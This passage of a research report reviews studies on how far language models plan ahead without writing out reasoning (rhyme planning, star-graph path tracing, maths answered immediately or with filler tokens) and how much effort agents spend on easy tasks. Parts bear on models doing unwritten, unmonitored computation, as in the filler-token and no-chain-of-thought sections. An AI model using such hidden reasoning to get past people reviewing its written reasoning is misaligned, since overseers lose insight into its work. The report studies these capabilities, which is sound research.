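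They applied the test to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model. Given the same couplet, it also found a rhyme, but by improvising. Of 60 short programming tasks that it could solve, it planned on 13 and improvised on 11. The test detected neither on the other 36. In one task it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. While writing a comma after the name of the list, it was already preparing for a "1" eight tokens later, which would tell the program which element to use. When the researchers suppressed the "1", the model closed the bracket instead and the program failed.

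Nainani and colleagues also gave these tasks to an earlier version of the model, which its developers had not yet trained to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures had been distributed at random among the 24 tasks, the chance that all six would be planned tasks was about 1 in 78. The sample is small and the model is weak, but the result suggests even very short plans were harder for it than improvising.

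Suppressing a representation can also break a model. In one case, the output became the word "the" repeated over and over. Nainani and colleagues excluded such cases from their counts, but it isn't always easy to tell a model that has lost its plan from one that has stopped working properly.

Hanna and Ameisen studied how this kind of planning changes with model size, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They gave the models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an" instead of "a", a model must settle on "accountant" before it writes the article. The largest model got "an" right more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always wrote "a". In cases where a model had failed, amplifying its representation of the planned word made it much more likely to write "an", so the representation affects the choice.

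Longer plans were rarer. In couplets, Hanna and Ameisen could often make the larger models switch to a new rhyme by changing the hidden state at the end of the first line. But the words leading up to the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did. The models had chosen an ending sound but mostly hadn't built the line around it.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes places in a network where a probe can read the coming rhyme from places where swapping in another poem's hidden state changes the rhyme. In *What's the plan?* (2026), changing the hidden state at the line break could alter the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B, a model of similar size.

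Hanna and Ameisen conclude that models learn to plan for particular common tasks, rather than using one planning mechanism everywhere. Models may learn to do this only after simpler ways to improve have run out. If planning is specific to each task, a model's success at one short unwritten plan is weak evidence that it will succeed at another.

Older evidence comes from games. Nainani and colleagues mention a 2024 study that found representations of good moves up to three moves ahead (counting both players' moves) inside the chess network Leela Chess Zero. Another study, from 2025, found that a network trained to play Sokoban represented the sequence of box moves it needed. So internal lookahead may partly explain why the chess networks did well on puzzles without a search program. However, each of these networks was trained on a single game in which looking ahead helps on almost every move.

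### Following a chain without writing

It is hard to count steps very well in any of these experiments, because a rhyme six words ahead may need only one decision. *The Depth Ceiling* (Yi Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a task where the number of steps is exact. The model gets a list of links that form a star, with several branches of equal length running from a centre. It also gets the name of the point at the end of one branch, and must immediately name the first point on that branch. All the branches look alike from the centre, so the model can beat guessing only by tracing the links between those two points.

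The researchers trained every model except GPT-5.4 on a single branch length and rewarded only the correct answer. OpenAI doesn't let outsiders train GPT-5.4, so the researchers tested it with its reasoning switched off.

| Model | How the researchers tested it | Longest branch it handled better than chance |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer | trained from scratch | 3 links |
| Qwen2.5-7B | further training | 3 links |
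| Qwen3-32B | further training | 5 links |
| GPT-4o | further training | 5 links |
| GPT-5.4 | no examples | 5 links |
| GPT-5.4 | examples in the prompt | 7 links |

A model did "better than chance" if it beat guessing by a statistically clear margin for at least one number of branches, so it could meet this standard without being reliable. Still, Sinha and colleagues found a limit at about the same number of steps. Without a chain of thought, no model in their experiment could reliably add more than six numbers. When Yi Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path, the models managed 20 links, the most the researchers tried, after only 20 rounds of adjustment.

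Tracing a branch isn't quite planning in this report's sense, because a model that works backwards from the end point has only one path towards the centre. For a branch of seven links, it needs six lookups in a row. The results therefore suggest how many dependent steps models can fit into a pass, and a five-step plan with choices at each step would probably be harder.

The limit seems to come from training more than from the number of layers, since adding layers to the small transformer didn't help. Models trained directly on branches of six to eight links never did better than guessing, but some models trained on shorter branches could handle eight links. Yi Xu and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which small transformers learned to look at least 15 steps ahead in one pass, because their training included easy problems as well as hard ones. The limit looks like the reachability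 problem from *Risks from Learned Optimization*, and one that training on a mix of easy and hard problems could fix fairly simply.

Another way around it is compilation. Yi Xu and colleagues first taught the small transformer to write out the path, then gradually removed the written steps during training. When there were two branches to choose from, the model learned to trace branches of six links perfectly without writing any steps. The method worked less well on more complicated stars. A language model that has written out many short plans might similarly learn to plan without writing, if its developers trained it to.

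Without such training, progress has been slow. With no examples in the prompt, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o could handle branches of four links, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, could handle five. By then, GPT-5 had written a valid plan of 1,729 steps. These models are therefore poor evidence that an agent's unwritten plans lengthen along with its written ones. But quetzal_rainbow's claim needs only five unwritten steps, and GPT-5.4 is near that length, though the task involved no choices and the model may not do it reliably.

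### Maths without a chain of thought

Real problems contain more useful information than a star of meaningless numbers. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tested language models on fairly easy competition maths and made them answer immediately. According to Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens*, Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% right. The model may have answered some of these by recognising a familiar type of problem, but the score shows that a strong model can solve many problems without writing out the steps that a person would want to write.

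He also added filler before the answer, such as a line of text counting "1 2 3", which raised the score to 51% even though it contained nothing about the problem. Repeating the problem many times had a similar effect. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that two earlier models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler on common tests, but leaves open whether larger models would. So models now seem able to work out more without writing it down, at least in maths.

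Filler text lets a model do more computation in parallel, but it barely lengthens the longest sequence of operations, because the text is fixed in advance and can't carry a result from the top layer back to the bottom. Filler should therefore help most with problems that need many possibilities checked at once, and least with long chains in which every step depends on the last. Searching 100,000 five-step plans is a problem of the first kind, though a six-point rise in maths doesn't show that the model used the extra computation to search.

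## How much effort capable agents spend on easy tasks

A model that could work out a five-step plan in a single forward pass may still write a thousand tokens before it acts. An agent also has to spend effort recognising that a task is easy before it can treat it that way.

Suppose that nine dripping taps in ten need only a tighter handle, which takes a plumber one unit of effort, and that the tenth needs a plan that takes 100. If she plans every repair, each one takes 100 units. If she can tell the two kinds apart with a look that takes *c* units, her average is

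*c* + 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = *c* + 10.9

so looking first saves effort as long as *c* is below about 89. But if she can only tell them apart by working out what would happen after each possible repair, the look takes about as much effort as the plan, and she might as well skip it.

This supports quetzal_rainbow's claim in one respect. An agent has to recognise when a rule applies, just as it has to recognise when a short plan will do. If recognition takes ten units of effort and applying the rule takes one, the rule takes 11 in total, while a familiar routine of five one-unit steps takes 15. The routine then needs about a third more effort than the rule, rather than five times as much.

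### Thirteen solutions to 2 + 3

The best-known example of wasted effort comes from *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, in which Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked several models for the sum of 2 and 3. The early reasoning models used about twenty times as many tokens as ordinary models. One reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, reached the answer after 39 tokens but wrote 901 in total. It gave 13 solutions, some of which converted the numbers to binary or Roman numerals.

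Chen and colleagues call this overthinking. QwQ could have avoided it by detecting that it had finished, without estimating beforehand how easy the question was. On three sets of maths problems, when a reasoning model found the right answer, its first solution was already correct more than 92% of the time. Much of the extra length seems to have been habit, because training QwQ to prefer its own shorter answers cut its token use on one of these sets by 49% without lowering its accuracy.

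Many easy questions need no written reasoning. In *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), most models that answered simple questions without written reasoning got over 90% right. Researchers at Apple found that such models did at least as well as reasoning models on the easiest puzzles.

Newer models often stop well before they have to. On the multiple-choice questions in *ReasonLab* (2026), models at a medium setting used 7% to 20% of the reasoning tokens they were allowed. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by about 13 percentage points. Increasing the token budget eightfold added at most about two points for any of the four model families tested.

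### Estimating the effort first

Agents that use tools can also waste effort by gathering information they don't need. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, give the example of an agent that spends several minutes replacing one icon on a web page because it rereads the project's files first. They measure waste against the cheapest sequence of actions that reliably does the job:

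waste = (*C* − *C*_min) / *C*_min

*C* is the agent's effort, measured as a weighted sum of time, tokens, tool calls and files read, and *C*_min is the same sum for the sequence that takes the least effort. A waste of 4 means that the agent used five times as much effort as it needed to.

In their method, the agent first estimates how much of the project a change will affect, using the wording of the request and at most one search. It then makes and tests the smallest edit that fits the estimate. If the test fails, the agent widens its search by one level, keeps what it has already found and tries again.

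Yin and Feng compared this method with others on 121 editing tasks in a simulator, which let them calculate *C*_min exactly. The simulator contains no language model, and every strategy can make any edit once it has found the right place.

| Strategy | Tasks solved | Average cost | Average waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything first | 100% | 122.9 | 12.9 |
| Fixed loop of searching and editing | 67% | 17.2 | 1.3 (solved tasks only) |
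| Search that adapts to what it finds | 100% | 22.1 | 1.2 |
| Estimate, execute, expand | 100% | 18.6 | 0.55 |
| Cheapest sufficient sequence | 100% | 11.7 | 0 |

The method costs 85% less and uses 91% fewer tokens than reading everything, but Yin and Feng designed the read-everything strategy as a worst case. The method costs 16% less overall than the adaptive search, but it costs more on the hardest tasks, where it sometimes starts too small.

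An agent can be bad at recognising easy tasks and still save effort, provided it can tell when a low-effort attempt has failed. When Yin and Feng reworded the requests to avoid the phrases that the estimator relied on, its estimates were right 67% of the time instead of 85%. The method still solved every task and used only 9% more effort. When it could not widen the search, it solved only 85% of the original tasks. The simulator's test caught every incomplete edit, but real tests may miss problems that aren't immediately visible.

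Yin and Feng also ran a small trial in which GPT-4o made five changes to a real software library, three times each. When told to estimate first, it used 18% fewer tokens than when told to read everything, and 4% fewer than in a plain loop of reasoning and acting. It succeeded in 14 of 15 runs when estimating first (the other hit the provider's usage limit), compared with 12 when told to read everything and 15 in the plain loop. Estimating first made no clear difference on the two one-line edits, where it ought to help most. GPT-4o read only one file for each of these edits even when told to read everything, so there was little waste to remove.

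### Planning the whole task or one step at a time

An agent that uses tools also has to decide how much to plan before its first action. In many agents, the model chooses one tool call, reads the result and then chooses the next. Alternatively, the model can write out all the calls at once, and the agent returns to it only if one fails, much as Fikes and colleagues' robot followed a stored plan while the plan's conditions held.

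Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compared the two on about 3,000 questions that required looking things up in databases or Wikipedia. Their example question, whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees, takes four calls to answer.

They found no consistent difference in accuracy, but planning everything at once typically used between a third and half as many tokens as planning one step at a time. On one set of database questions, GPT-5-mini got 90% right with a whole plan, using about 22,900 tokens per question, and 91% right one step at a time, using about 100,800. Most of the saving came from not resending the model's instructions and list of tools with each call. Providers usually charge less for such input than for the text a model writes, so the saving in money is probably smaller than the saving in tokens.

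The average combines some large differences in opposite directions. On another set of database questions, Gemini 3 Flash got 75% right when it made a whole plan but only 58% when it planned one step at a time, apparently because it kept getting stuck. It repeated an identical call on 36% of those questions with step-by-step planning and on almost none with whole plans. On the Wikipedia questions, Qwen3-235B did better with step-by-step planning, getting 62% right compared with 52% with whole plans.

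These were all well-defined data tasks, where the question largely determines what the agent has to look up. Otani and colleagues acknowledge that step-by-step planning may still be better when an agent has to explore. A plumber can write out the whole repair in advance only if she knows that kind of tap.

*Select-then-Solve* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens the same models use when they work in several different ways. The table compares answering directly with planning one action at a time (the shortest possible plan) and with planning the whole task. The success rates are for GPT-5, and the last two columns show the number of tokens divided by the success rate.

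| Method | Tokens (direct answer = 1) | Knowledge questions right | Web-research tasks right | Tokens per right answer, knowledge | Tokens per right answer, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 1.0 | 88% | 28% | 1.1 | 3.6 |
| One action at a time | 4.0 | 89% | 72% | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Plan for the whole task | 6.9 | 83% | 68% | 8.3 | 10.1 |

If a direct answer takes 1,000 tokens, each correct answer to a knowledge question takes about 1,100 tokens without a plan and 8,300 with a full one. The last two columns are rough because they use token figures averaged over all kinds of task. Web search was available to the planning agents but not for direct answers, so the large gain on research tasks isn't all due to planning.

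Whole plans used more tokens than single steps in Zhou and colleagues' study, while Otani and colleagues found the opposite. This is likely because Zhou and colleagues' agents went back to the model to carry out the steps, while the calls in Otani and colleagues' study ran without it. Planning ahead saves tokens when the plan can be carried out without using the model again.

Letting an agent take more steps can also use many more tokens, mainly on harder tasks. *Efficient Agents* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) limited a web-research agent to 4, 8 or 12 steps per task. As the limit rose, the agent's average token use rose from 88,000 to 171,000 and then 243,000, while its success rate rose from 42% to 53% and then stayed there. On the easiest tasks, raising the limit from 8 to 12 added only 12,000 tokens, presumably because the agent had usually finished by then. On the hardest tasks, the same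 change added 206,000 tokens and no successes.

### Letting the model choose how much to reason

In adaptive thinking, the system chooses how much to reason about each request, and the user at most sets a general effort level. According to *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), Anthropic now recommends this approach. OpenAI and Google also offer effort levels, but similar settings from different companies can lead to very different amounts of computation.

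Telling a model to use its judgement may not work. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, told language models to plan only when necessary, but the models often planned before every action or never planned at all. Both extremes did worse than planning every few actions. Planning too often used extra tokens, and agents that kept changing their plans also tended to go back and forth. When Zhou and colleagues let models choose their own way of working for each task, only GPT-5 benefited, and the weaker models did worse than if they had answered directly.

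Training worked better. Paglieri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on examples that mixed planning with plain action, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for every token of planning. In a survival game similar to Minecraft, it scored slightly higher than a model almost nine times its size without this training, and wrote 85% fewer tokens. With a higher penalty, it wrote fewer plans and played almost as well. They suggest that the model had absorbed some of the planning into its weights, which would be compilation.

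Training a model to reason less can also make it less accurate. *When2Think* (2026) reports that one earlier method for shortening reasoning lowered a model's accuracy on a hard maths test by 10 percentage points. The paper's method, which adapts the amount of reasoning to the problem, raised accuracy by 10 points with 28% fewer tokens.

*TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) provides an independent measurement for the models of late 2026. It gave ten models 125 visual puzzles that people solve by clicking and dragging, and compared how much reasoning each model wrote on the hardest and easiest quarters. GPT-6 Astra wrote 2.3 times as much on the hardest puzzles as on the easiest, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 1.8 times as much. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote at most 7% more. Models with higher ratios also tended to solve more puzzles.

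The strongest models didn't reason more overall. Astra solved 74% of the puzzles with an average of 319 reasoning tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used about 24,000 and solved 32%. This is good evidence that some current models reason little on easy tasks. However, the puzzles mostly test spatial understanding, and Kimi K3 ran at a higher effort setting than the others. Hard puzzles may also take more clicks, so a model could use more reasoning tokens on them even if it reasoned equally long before each click.

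In other tests, effort rises with difficulty in nearly all models. In *GIM* (2026), a set of problems that combine several kinds of thinking, token use grew roughly exponentially with difficulty. But the token count includes the problem text, so part of the rise may come from harder problems being longer.

A model can use more tokens on hard problems without having recognised them as hard in advance. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave Qwen and DeepSeek models exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths questions with a single token budget for the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in order, and the number of points each was worth made little difference. The correlation between a question's difficulty and the tokens used on it was 0.33 in the short exams and 0.11 in the long ones. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models react to difficulty once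 they are working on a question and don't plan for it.

The correlation may be weaker simply because the models used no tokens on about half or more of the questions in the longest exams, so difficulty could not affect their effort on those questions. Still, a model that was good at spotting easy questions would have looked for them before its token budget ran out.

An agent with a single easy task doesn't need to know beforehand that the task is easy if it stops as soon as it has a good answer. Judging difficulty in advance matters more when tasks compete for the same effort, as when a contractor has to finish a roof and fix a dripping tap before dark.
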